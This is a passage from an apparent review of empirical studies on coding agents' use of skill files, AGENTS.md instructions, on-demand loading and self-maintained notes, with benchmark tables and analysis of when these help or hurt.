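Skills had no consistent effect on cost, whereas instruction files raised it by about a fifth in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues. Of the ten configurations with price data, six became cheaper with skills and four became more expensive. With skills, Opus 4.7's average cost per attempt fell from $10.99 to $6.37 in OpenHands but rose from $5.21 to $6.74 in Claude Code. A skill adds text to the conversation, but it can also save the agent a long search for a method.

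### A second study of the same tasks

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, ran the same 87 tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. They use "downstream utility" to mean the change in pass rate when an agent receives a skill. The benchmark's skills raised the pass rate in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points and by 12.8 on average.

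Codex with GPT-5.5 appears in both studies but gained much less in this one. Its pass rate rose 11.9 points, from 42.2% to 54.0%, compared with 19.7 points in SkillsBench. Failure to open the skills probably doesn't explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues explicitly told the agents to use them. The two teams may have used different versions or settings of Codex. The size of the gain depends on details of the set-up that "GPT-5.5 in Codex" doesn't specify.

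### More skills and longer skills

In SkillsBench, the gain was smaller for tasks with four or more skills and close to zero for those with the longest documentation.

| Skills supplied with the task | Tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 23 | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 10.1 |
| Compact text | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard text | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed text | 38 | 14.5 |
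| Comprehensive text | 5 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that short, focused skills work better than exhaustive ones, but they did not test a longer and a shorter skill on the same task. The table compares different tasks, and those that need four skills may be harder to help with. The length groups are based on the combined text of all of a task's SKILL.md files, so tasks with many skills probably tend to fall into the longer groups. The patterns for length and number of skills may therefore partly be the same pattern. The near-zero gain comes from five tasks, too few to show that long documentation is useless.

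Cheng and colleagues varied the instructions for using the same skills on the 41 tasks that have at least three skills. In one condition, agents received the skills with only a general request to use them. In another, they also received a plan that listed the skill to use at each step, the files the step should produce, and the later steps that needed those files. The plan raised the pass rate by 6.5 points for two of the three configurations and by 11.4 points for the third. On the 11 tasks with five or six skills, the gains were 21 to 27 points.

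This suggests that agents often struggle to combine several skills, and that the number of skills isn't a problem in itself. One task was to extract dates and totals from photographs of receipts into a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts without the plan and passed all three with it. In one successful attempt, it checked the saved text of the receipts, corrected the extracted values and rebuilt the spreadsheet. But the researchers wrote each plan by hand after reading the task, so the plans supplied part of the work as well as coordinating the skills. An ordinary user would have to write the plan or rely on the agent to do it.

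### Whether the skills caused the gain

The two conditions in SkillsBench differ only in the skills, so the skills almost certainly caused the improvement. However, Li and colleagues selected tasks where skills help. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers tried the tasks with and without skills and rejected those where the results didn't differ. The average gain across all the tasks people might reasonably attempt with a skill is therefore probably smaller than the gain on the benchmark.

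Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no length-matched control, in which the agent receives an equally long but irrelevant text. Part of the gain could therefore come from simply having more text, whatever its content. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary? (2026)*, a study of a code-writing skill, argues that every test of this kind should include such a control.

In *Signal or Noise?*, Yang and Fan (2026) tested 31 public web-development skills on 50 programming projects with 20 tasks each. They put each skill's whole SKILL.md in the agent's prompt and gave the agent two tries at each task. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, compared with no skill.

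| Model | Matching skill | Irrelevant skill of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.2 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | −2.3 | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

The irrelevant text didn't improve the average for any of the models, and it clearly hurt two of them, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Coder. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists? (2026)* reports a similar result for data analysis. Agents passed 68.3% of attempts without a skill, 66.9% with a skill-like text about office supplies, and 67.5% with a model-written data-science skill of the same length. These differences could all be due to chance.

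Extra text is therefore unlikely to explain a gain of 16.6 points. Even if the random rules that Zhang and colleagues tested did help Claude Code, the effect was much too small to account for results like the one on the flood task. It is still unknown which part of a curated skill produces the gain. A plain reference page that names the right statistical distribution might have helped just as much as a procedure for using it.

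### Public skills in software repositories

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Skills-Bench*, started from skills instead of tasks. They chose 98 public skills for concrete software work and matched each with a real GitHub repository. A language model then read each skill and wrote ten programming tasks that should exercise it without revealing its methods. A model also turned each task's requirements into automatic tests.

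Four configurations attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, giving 3,920 pairs of attempts. The harness loaded the skill at the start, so the agent couldn't overlook it. Each attempt's score is the share of tests that pass, so an agent that passes 15 of 16 tests scores 93.8%, where a pass-or-fail benchmark would record a failure.

The average score rose by 0.34 points. In 69.2% of the pairs, the agent passed exactly the same tests with and without the skill. Han and colleagues found a statistically significant improvement for four skills, a significant decline for two, and no significant effect for the other 92.

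Some of those six effects may be due to chance, because about 5 of 98 useless skills would seem to have an effect at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. The tests could also miss a modest real effect, because each uses only ten tasks. The clearest success is a skill for Viper, a library that reads a program's configuration settings. The skill raised the average score by 17.7 points and helped in all four tested configurations. Agents used Viper in all 40 attempts with the skill but in only 20 of 40 without it. In the other 20, they often wrote their own, less reliable code.

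Another skill, for the testing tool Vitest, shows why the same file may help one agent and do nothing for another. Vitest wasn't installed in the project. Codex with the small GPT-5.4 mini model installed the required tools in 4 of 10 tasks without the skill and in all 10 with it, and its score rose by 41.3 points. The other three configurations installed them almost every time even without the skill, so it could add little.

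Han and colleagues conclude more generally that a skill's value depends on the configuration. When they ran the same model in Codex and Claude Code, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Yang and Fan likewise found almost no correlation between a skill's effects on different models. But both results would also occur if most skills had no real effect, because random differences don't carry over from one agent to another. The Vitest example is better evidence, because the logs record what changed.

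### Why the results differ

Earlier editions of the two benchmarks disagreed as well. Yang and Fan cite a gain of 16.2 points for SkillsBench, and no improvement from 39 of 49 skills in SWE-Skills-Bench. The newer editions differ in several ways that could matter:

| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Selected for quality | Public skills from a marketplace |
| Tasks | Written by people, in eight fields | Written by a model from each skill, all in software |
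| Selection of tasks | Skills had to make a difference | Not based on results |
| Loading | The agent opens the skill | The harness loads it at the start |
| Average without skills | 33.9% | 76.6% |
| Average with skills | 50.5% | 76.9% |
| Normalised gain | 25.5% | About 1.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.6 were tested on both benchmarks. They gained 11.5 and 20.6 points in SkillsBench, but neither changed by as much as one point in any configuration of SWE-Skills-Bench, so the choice of models isn't the main reason for the difference. The higher starting score in SWE-Skills-Bench left less room for improvement, but that doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the normalised gain accounts for it and is still tiny.

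Skills have less to add on software tasks, because models have seen so much code and documentation in training. But skills still raised scores on the software tasks in SkillsBench by 11.6 points, so the subject area explains only part of the difference. How the teams selected and wrote their tasks probably explains more. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no difference, while Han and colleagues did not filter theirs this way. The tasks in SWE-Skills-Bench also come with long specifications that name the files to change and list edge cases. An agent needs a skill less when it has such a specification, just as clear task descriptions may have hidden some of the value of instruction files.

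#### Testing the quality of the skills

The skills in SkillsBench scored much higher for quality than the average public skill. Cheng and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the benchmark's skills with published ones. They used the 23 tasks that have a single skill, searched 37,596 marketplace skills for alternatives, and had a model choose the five most relevant to each task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that passed, with the last column averaged over the five alternatives.

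| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's skill | Most relevant public skill | Five public skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2 | 49.3 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0 | 44.9 | 40.6 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 16.5 |

Averaged over the three configurations, the benchmark's skills added 10.1 points and the public skills added 4.4. Using public skills thus removed more than half of the gain, even though each had at least 100 downloads and a model had read its full text before choosing it. Someone who picks a skill by its title would probably do worse. The public skills still added more here than in SWE-Skills-Bench, which suggests that the choice of tasks also matters.

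These figures are rough because each pass rate comes from 69 attempts, so a single attempt changes it by 1.4 points. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents (2026)*, which used 30 SkillsBench tasks, estimates that it could reliably detect only effects of at least about 8 to 16 points. The comparison also favours the benchmark's skills, because the benchmark's reviewers kept only tasks on which those skills made a difference.

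The logs show how a relevant skill can fall short. One task requires an agent to clean up laboratory results that different hospitals might record in different units. The public skill with the highest relevance converts medical units, but only if the agent already knows which unit each value is in, and working that out is much of the task. The next skill on the list includes clinical ranges that help identify wrong units, and instructions for handling incomplete rows.

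Cheng and colleagues therefore had a model list the operations each task requires and rank the five skills by how many they support. The new first choices had pass rates 4.3 to 5.8 points higher than the old ones, or three or four extra passes per configuration. The researchers devised the method after looking at the same tasks, so it needs a test on new ones. Still, it seems sensible for people, too, to check whether a skill covers the difficult part of a job.

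### How skills make performance worse

*The Regression Tax* (2026) separates the tasks an agent passes only with skills (gains) from those it passes only without them (regressions). A skill with ten gains and ten regressions has an average effect of zero, but it would be a poor choice for anyone whose work resembles the tasks that regressed.

In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had a lower pass rate with skills. The declines were small. The largest, on two tasks, was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 attempts in each condition, and others were a single attempt. Some or even most of the 13 could therefore be due to chance. Li and colleagues nevertheless found recurring problems when they compared the logs. Some skills led the agent to use a heavy method instead of a simpler one. Others replaced an approach that the agent would have handled better, or led it to a tool that it couldn't debug.

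Cheng and colleagues found a much clearer failure on exam scheduling, one of the two tasks with the largest decline. The task allows any method, but the skills favour integer programming, which states the problem as equations for a solver program. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills, at least once by using a simple search. With the skills, it ran out of time on all three. In one of these attempts, it corrected a mistake in the equations and then spent the remaining time debugging the solver. GPT-5.5 also had a solver stop early, but it switched to a simpler method and passed. The skills' advice was sound in principle, but it harmed an agent that could neither implement it nor switch to another method.

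A skill can also lead an agent to disregard the user's instructions. In SWE-Skills-Bench, one task told the agent to create four workflow files in a folder called `ci/`, but the first line of the skill's template for such files gave `.github/workflows/` as the location. Claude Code with the small Haiku 4.5 model followed the template, and 14 of 16 tests failed because the files were in the wrong folder. Without the skill, it passed all 16. The same thing happened on two other tasks for this skill, which lowered its average score with Haiku by 22.8 points. This resembles the cases where agents followed outdated instruction files that the code contradicted, except that here the skill conflicted with an explicit request.

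Serious failures often involve such displaced files. Han and colleagues found 118 pairs in which the score fell by at least 50 points with the skill, and in 39 of them the tests reported the agent's output as missing or in the wrong place. The worst skill overall, a guide to Python's asyncio library for running several operations at once, lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in all four configurations. This decline is harder to explain. Han and colleagues' only explanation is that the skill's broad guidance fits the tasks poorly, but all four configurations faced the same ten tasks and tests, so a fault in those tests could also produce a consistent decline.

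Yang and Fan found the most reliable losses on easy tasks, where the pass rate fell by 4.0 to 10.7 points depending on the model. They suggest that a skill can make agents less flexible when they try again. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong text for a button may choose differently on its second try, but if a skill prescribes the wrong text, the agent repeats it and fails again. They illustrate this with one log, so the mechanism is not yet established. Their method may overstate the harm in everyday use because it kept the whole skill in the prompt for all 20 tasks of a project, whereas progressive disclosure would normally load it only when the agent judged it useful.

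The proposed remedies follow from these failures, but none has been tested directly. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors state when a skill doesn't apply and give a simpler fallback method. Han and colleagues advise against templates with fixed paths and values. In the release skill for the JavaScript library, for example, an author could write "update the project's changelog" and let the agent find the file, instead of naming `CHANGELOG.md`. That would prevent the skill from creating a second changelog in a project that keeps its own elsewhere, but the agent could fail to find the right file.

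## Experiments on loading files only when needed

When a skill loads only on demand, the agent has to notice that it needs the skill, and it often fails to. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two harnesses and found that agents opened the relevant skill in 32% to 97% of runs. Text that loads at the start of every session avoids this risk but takes up space in sessions that don't need it.

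A skill improves a result only if the agent opens it, follows it and then completes the task. Suppose an agent gets a release right in 40% of attempts on its own and in 80% after opening `release-library`. If it opens the skill in a quarter of attempts, its overall success rate is:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%

The skill adds 40 points when an agent reads it, but the average rises by only 10 because the agent often doesn't open it. A mediocre skill that the agent always opens could produce the same average, so a benchmark that reports only the average can't distinguish the two. The first skill needs a better description, while the second needs better instructions.

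The more skills a job needs, the more likely an agent is to leave at least one unopened. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Skill Roulette* that an agent with a 60% chance of opening each of four skills will open all four only about 13% of the time, if the decisions are independent.

### How often agents open a relevant skill

Han, Xu and colleagues wrote 177 tasks for 79 real skills, most of them from public GitHub repositories. The agent started with only the skill's name, description and file path. The researchers checked the log to see whether the agent opened the skill, then scored the run against a hidden list of the steps the skill requires and the actions it forbids. The table gives percentages.

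| Model | Opened the skill, Claude Code | Opened the skill, Codex | Required steps met after opening, Claude Code | Required steps met after opening, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 62.5 | 49.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6 | 83.6 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0 | 88.1 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 59.2 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6 | 68.4 | 59.0 | 30.4 |
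| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.7 | 70.6 | 57.6 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 32.4 | 70.6 | 63.8 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Three of the models opened skills about twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code, so the invocation rate depends on both the model and the harness. Opening a skill and following it also seem to be separate abilities. In Claude Code, GLM-5.1 opened the skill a third as often as Opus 4.8 but followed it just as well after opening it.

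Even the best agents completed less than two-thirds of the required steps. The skill text probably influenced them less than that figure suggests, because the averages imply that DeepSeek and GLM in Claude Code completed about a third of the steps in runs where they never opened the skill. This happened even though the researchers had tried to exclude anything an agent would do anyway.

Li and colleagues concluded more reassuringly from SkillsBench that "skill discovery is usually not the bottleneck", which their counts only partly support. Agents opened at least one of a task's skills in 73% of attempts on average, ranging from 46.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands to 99.2% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. About two-thirds of the failed attempts came after the agent had opened a skill, so most failures had a cause other than not opening one.

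But discovery was clearly a problem for some configurations. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened a skill in 54.0% of attempts and passed 68.7% of those. The published figures imply that it passed about 34% of the rest, almost the same as its 33.8% pass rate without any skills. In Gemini CLI, the same model opened a skill in 90.4% of attempts, and its overall pass rate was 8 percentage points higher than in OpenHands. The comparison is imperfect because an agent may be more likely to open skills on the tasks where they help most.

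Removing the agent's choice of which skills to load gives a cleaner measure of how much that choice hurts performance. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) ran 84 SkillsBench tasks with the benchmark's skills installed and, in one condition, told the agent to load all of them.

| Model and harness | Told to load every skill | Agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 55.4% | 51.2% |
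| Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen Code | 41.2% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 | 38.5% | 38.9% |

Qwen scored almost 10 points lower when it chose for itself whether to open skills than when it was instructed to open them, while Kimi's score did not drop. Claude scored 4 points lower, but with 252 attempts in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. Without the instruction, Kimi already opened at least one skill in 86% of attempts, compared with 62% for Claude, so the instruction could add little for Kimi. Claude opened every curated skill in only 49% of attempts, which would not show up in a count of attempts where it opened at least one.

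### The Skill Roulette experiment

These studies show that agents miss skills but reveal little about why. Lee and colleagues designed *Skill Roulette* to find out. It is a registered report, published before data collection, so it contains hypotheses and an analysis plan but no invocation rates yet.

The plan is for 20,400 trials in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Every trial starts from a fresh copy of a small JavaScript web server written for research. In one task, the agent has to make the server read the headers sent with each request, and the matching skill has the name "Request header reading". Three skills for other kinds of work normally sit beside it. Lee and colleagues will vary nine things:

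| Factor | What changes between trials |
|---|---|
| Name and description | Sixteen combinations, from an opaque name with the description "None" to full detail in both |
| Competing skills | Four near-duplicates replace the usual set |
| Conflicting labels | The name suggests one kind of task and the description another |
| Number of skills | 1, 6, 14 or 140 |
| Contrary instructions | A line that discourages skills or contradicts the task, placed in a code comment, a document, the instruction file, the request or the system prompt |
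| Pressure to use skills | From no instruction to an order to use the skill by name |
| Wording of the request | Five edits, such as adding urgency or describing only the symptom |
| Combined requests | All four tasks in one prompt |
| Unrequested actions | Whether an available skill leads the agent to run tests or update code comments that nobody mentioned |

Before the main trials, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 must open the right skill in 60 out of 60 attempts for each kind of task. An agent with a true success rate of 95% would pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the test ensures that the basic pairing of task and skill works. It also favours Claude Code in any comparison between harnesses, because the team will revise tasks and skills until that configuration passes.

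Most conditions have only ten trials per kind of task and configuration. Two such conditions will differ significantly only if their invocation rates are at least 40 percentage points apart, so the experiment can detect large effects but will often miss moderate ones. The skills contain only generic instructions, so the trials can show whether an agent opens a skill but not whether the skill improves the work.

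The test of unrequested actions matters because a skill's description is in the context window even if the agent never opens the skill. For example, a team that installs a testing skill might find that its agent runs tests after every small edit. The closest existing evidence comes from 53 tasks that Han, Xu and colleagues wrote to resemble a skill's topic without needing its procedure. The models that used skills best on suitable tasks tended to open them more often on these tasks too, mostly when asked for documents about a related subject. This pattern is tentative because only six models were tested, but it suggests that pushing an agent to open more skills will also cause more needless openings.

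### When an agent half follows a skill

Opening a skill can lead an agent to complete less of a task. Han, Xu and colleagues took 779 Claude Code runs in which the agent had opened the skill and compared each with a run of the same model on the same task without any skills. They scored each skill run from 0 to 1, with 70% of the weight on required steps and 30% on respecting prohibitions. Runs that scored above about 0.5 completed more of the task than the matching runs without skills, and lower-scoring runs completed less.

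Their explanation is that an agent commits to the skill's tools or file format, fails to carry the method through, and produces a worse result than it would have with its own approach. The exam-scheduling failure in the study by Cheng and colleagues, where the agent got stuck debugging a solver, fits this well. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because an agent that runs into trouble for any other reason will probably also skip steps and fail the task. Low scores and poor results would therefore go together even if the skill did no harm.

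### Choosing from larger collections

Most projects offer an agent only a few skills. Lee and colleagues cite a median of four among repositories with 1,000 to 9,000 stars and more than one skill. A company library or a marketplace poses a different problem because the pool of skills is large. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) divides this problem into retrieval, which narrows the pool to a few candidates, and selection, in which the agent decides what to open.

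Installing a moderate number of unrelated skills does limited harm. Han, Xu and colleagues installed the right skill with randomly chosen others, for totals of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills. The invocation rate fell between 1 and 10 skills and then changed little. When agents failed, they usually opened no skill at all, and the few wrong choices mostly involved skills with broad descriptions, such as one on software architecture. *Skill or Skip?* (2026) reports similar stability for a model trained to open skills selectively. Its success rate was 24.2% with 18 listed skills, 25.4% with 38 and 21.4% with 68, and the model opened irrelevant skills at most 2% of the time.

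Liu and colleagues added similar skills, which a search had returned as relevant to the task, while keeping the total at five. Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2% to 43.5%, and the share of attempts in which it opened every curated skill fell from 49% to 31%. A few similar skills may therefore do more harm than dozens of unrelated ones, though no experiment has compared the two on the same tasks.

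With hundreds of skills, the results depend heavily on the model and the test. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models, chose correctly more than 90% of the time from up to 20 skills but only about 20% of the time from 200. *SkillCoach* (2026), which tested skill selection but not task execution, found that one of the breaking points came only at about 194 distractors.

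In a pilot experiment, *SkillSeek* (2026) put all 192 skills from its pool into the context of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This worked less well than selecting a few skills, even with a plain keyword search. The paper acknowledges that a stronger model might handle more text.

Liu and colleagues also tested a realistic marketplace search by building a collection of 34,198 public skills. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

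| Skills available | Pass rate | Gain over no skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | 20.0 |
| Curated skills, agent chooses | 51.2% | 15.8 |
| Curated skills among similar ones | 43.5% | 8.1 |
| Search of the collection, curated skills included | 40.1% | 4.7 |
| Search of the collection, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 3.0 |

More than three-quarters of the benefit disappears when the agent has to find the skills itself. Part of the loss comes from the search, since even the best method, which let Claude rewrite its queries and inspect the results, put only 65.5% of the right skills among the first five. With the curated skills removed, Claude opened a skill in only 16% of attempts. Opening few skills may have been the right choice, because Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse in this condition than with no skills.

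Short descriptions probably limit the search as well. Lee and colleagues cite SkillRouter, a test with 80,000 skills, in which hiding the full instructions from search methods lowered their accuracy by 37 to 44 points. A marketplace can search the full text to find candidates, but the agent still has to choose among them from their descriptions, and it may not use a skill even if it can choose correctly. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), Gemini CLI picked 77.3% of the right skills from a pool of 20 similar ones when asked to select, but used only 66.2% of them when it did the task.

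There is less evidence on libraries with thousands of installed skills. *SkillOps* (2026) describes a system for maintaining skill libraries. With 2,000 skills, the system succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, over 31 percentage points ahead of the next-best method. Its developers ran the test themselves. They also raised the share of damaged skills from 15% to 90% as the library grew, so the other methods' weaker results can't be attributed to library size alone.

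### Always-loaded text compared with retrieval

Han, Xu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of the two loading methods, because they kept the skill's text the same. In paired Codex runs, the agent started with either the full skill in its initial instructions or only the usual short entry. Preloading made agents more likely to engage with the skill, especially those that had often missed it. When agents used the skill under both methods, they followed it about equally well. Always-loaded text therefore helps mostly because the agent can't fail to open it.

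Khatri's experiment with two agents also included an on-demand condition. Instead of AGENTS.md, the agent got a folder of wiki pages and a line in its prompt telling it to consult them.

| Runs that passed | No context | AGENTS.md always loaded | Wiki on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24 of 45 | 25 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 30 of 51 | 29 of 51 | 27 of 51 |

Neither method made a detectable difference. But in two of the three repositories, the wiki was a broader, automatically generated text, about 10 times as long as the AGENTS.md in one and 18 times as long in the other. The content changed along with the loading method, so the effect of loading can't be isolated from these totals.

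Only opshin, the compiler with the slow tests, had the same text in both conditions. On its tasks, Claude Code ran the full test suite 1.67 times per run with the wiki, even less often than with AGENTS.md (2.44), and the runs took about as long on average. With so few tasks, this shows only that a warning can work when the agent has to fetch it.

Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed, and attributed the failures to faulty designs and coding errors that no fact in AGENTS.md would have prevented. If that is right, the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference between loading methods, because the text would have helped little however it was loaded.

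The largest reported advantage for always-loaded text comes from a test by Vercel, the company that develops Next.js, a website framework that can write a block into a project's AGENTS.md. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tasks that use Next.js 16 features too new to be in the model's training data. mcp.directory's *CLAUDE.md vs AGENTS.md vs Skills* dates Vercel's article to 27 January 2026.

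| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A documentation skill | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases. When told to explore the project and then use the skill, it invoked the skill in more than 95% of cases. Telling it that it "MUST" invoke the skill worked less well, because the agent read the documentation first and overlooked parts of the project.

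The winning AGENTS.md combined the two methods. It held an 8-kilobyte list of file locations and an instruction for the agent to prefer the documentation to its own memory, and the agent still opened the documents on demand. So the test supports putting a good index in the context window, but it doesn't show that all of the documentation belongs there.

Vercel doesn't give the number of tasks, but every published pass rate fits a set of 19, where one task is worth about 5 points. (The 56% of cases in which the skill went unopened doesn't fit, so that figure may come from a different count, such as repeated runs.) The index would then have beaten the skill with an instruction by four tasks. The agent's failure to open the skill may not fully explain why the skill didn't help without the instruction. If opening it adds about 27 points, as the 79% pass rate with the instruction implies, then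 opening it 44% of the time should have added about 12. That is only two tasks out of 19, so the missing gain could be chance. Vercel has an interest in developers adopting its AGENTS.md block, and nobody independent seems to have repeated the test.

### When always-loaded text is worth its cost

The answer depends on how often sessions need the text and how reliably the agent would open it. Let q be the share of sessions that need a skill, r the chance that the agent opens it when needed, b the length of its instructions and m the length of its name and description. Loading the instructions every time uses b − m − qrb more tokens per session than loading them on demand. In return, the agent has them in an extra q(1 − r) of sessions. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the price of each miss avoided. For a 1,200-token skill with a 100-token description:

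| Sessions that need the skill | Agent opens it when needed | Extra tokens per miss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 70% | 4,500 |
| Half | 97% | 35,000 |
| One in 50 | 70% | 181,000 |
| One in 50 | 97% | 1.8 million |

These figures include each token once per session and don't account for repeated calls or caching. They also exclude any harm from irrelevant text, which lowered the pass rates of two of the four models Yang and Fan tested.

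Always loading a text makes sense if most sessions need it, if it is no longer than its description would be, or if missing it even once would do serious harm. For a long procedure that few sessions need, a pointer is usually better. For example, a 20-token line in AGENTS.md could tell the agent to use `release-library` for releases. If one session in 50 involved a release, and the line raised invocation from 44% to 95%, as a similar line did for Vercel, it would add about 2,000 tokens across all sessions for each extra use of the skill, plus the skill itself when the agent opens it. The rule against publishing by hand should still go in AGENTS.md in full, because agents that never open the release skill are the most likely to break it.

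## Experiments with files that agents write for themselves

Agents that write their own files have done both better and worse than agents without any. Li and colleagues had agents write a skill before attempting each SkillsBench task, and pass rates fell by 8 to 12 points. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a model revise its notes after each attempt, and its average score on a test of everyday computer tasks rose by 17 points. Revising after an attempt lets an agent record what happened rather than only what it already believed, which probably explains a good part of the difference, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

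### The learning cycle

Suppose an agent releases a new version of the JavaScript library, and the publishing job fails because the changelog has no heading for that version. A full cycle of learning would go like this:

1. The agent attempts the release.
2. It gets feedback, here the publishing job's error message.
3. It extracts a lesson: check the changelog heading before pushing the tag.
4. It edits SKILL.md to add that check.
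5. It tests the edit by repeating the release in a copy of the repository.
6. A later session opens the skill and follows the new step.

Voyager went through most of this cycle and checked each program before saving it. Many later methods skip the fifth step and save the lesson untested.

A better score can come from the feedback, the extra computation or the saved text. Feedback may reveal the answer to one particular task, and extra attempts raise the chance that one of them succeeds. The file is worth keeping only if the saved text itself helps. Isolating that effect requires testing the file on new tasks, against an agent that had as many attempts but no file.

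### Writing a skill before the task

Li and colleagues split each task into two sessions. In the creator session, an agent received the task's instructions, its environment and Anthropic's own skill for writing skills. They prompted it to write skills for this type of task and not to solve the task itself. It had no test results to learn from. In the solver session, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

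| Configuration | No skill | Self-generated skill | Curated skill | Change from self-generated skill (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 | −11.5 |

To find out why, Li and colleagues audited a small number of attempts, mostly ones with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of 12 audited attempts with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never listed, read or mentioned the generated skills. The harnesses automatically point the agent to curated skills, but apparently not to the generated ones.

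That explains why the skills didn't help but not why scores fell, since an agent that never opens a file should do about as well as an agent without one. Missing attempts could account for at most 1 point of the drop in Codex and 3 points in Gemini CLI. Perhaps solvers opened bad skills more often outside the audited sample, or the runs differed from the baseline in some unreported way. The drops of 11 points are therefore poor evidence that the text itself did harm.

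In Claude Code, the two sessions ran back to back within each attempt, so writing the skill could take effort away from the task. One task was to convert a 3D model to another file format. The creator produced a correct file and checked it, but left it in a temporary folder because its prompt included an instruction not to solve the task. The attempt then ended with the skill half written and no answer submitted. A skill used for a hundred tasks could save more time than it took to write, but each of these was used for only one.

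Some solvers did use their skill and repeated its mistakes. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the creator wrote as a "critical gotcha" that the coordinates were in millimetres, and supplied a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without questioning it and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill warns against this assumption. The mistake was understandable, since the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well. In another task, the generated skill left out a cross-check that the curated skill contains, and its own limits were too loose to catch an implausible result.

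The clearest success came on a task about a web page whose layout jumps around, where Claude Code passed every attempt with its own skill and none with the curated one. This result is suspicious because the agent that wrote the skill had worked inside the environment that the tests would later inspect. The skill named the faulty components and listed every identifier the tests check, so it would be useless on any other website.

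So this experiment doesn't measure well how much harm self-generated skills do, but it gives no sign that they help when the agent writes them in advance. Two tests described earlier also showed no clear benefit, since pass rates stayed about the same with a model-written data-science skill and with AGENTS.md files from `/init` in well-documented repositories.

### Notes that a model keeps as it works

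Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, gave a model a set of notes and had it update them as it worked through a series of questions. One model does two jobs under different prompts. As the generator (Gen) it answers question *x* using the current notes *M*, and as the curator (Cur) it then updates the notes:

*y*ᵢ = Gen(*x*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)
*M*ᵢ₊₁ = Cur(*M*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)

The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution worked and what to add, correct or delete. A second version of the method looks up the three most similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them, then updates the notes before answering the new question.

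The experiment has unusually good controls. One control uses the same detailed prompt but keeps the notes empty. Another pastes in similar past questions and answers word for word, with no curation. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the second version of the method in the last column. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

| Test | Plain prompt | Detailed prompt, empty notes | Past answers pasted in | Curated notes |
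|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |
| Game of 24, Claude | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Equation puzzles, GPT-4o | 50.0 | 88.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| AIME maths exams 2020–24, Claude | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), Claude | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| Engineering questions, GPT-4o | 53.2 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 51.2 |

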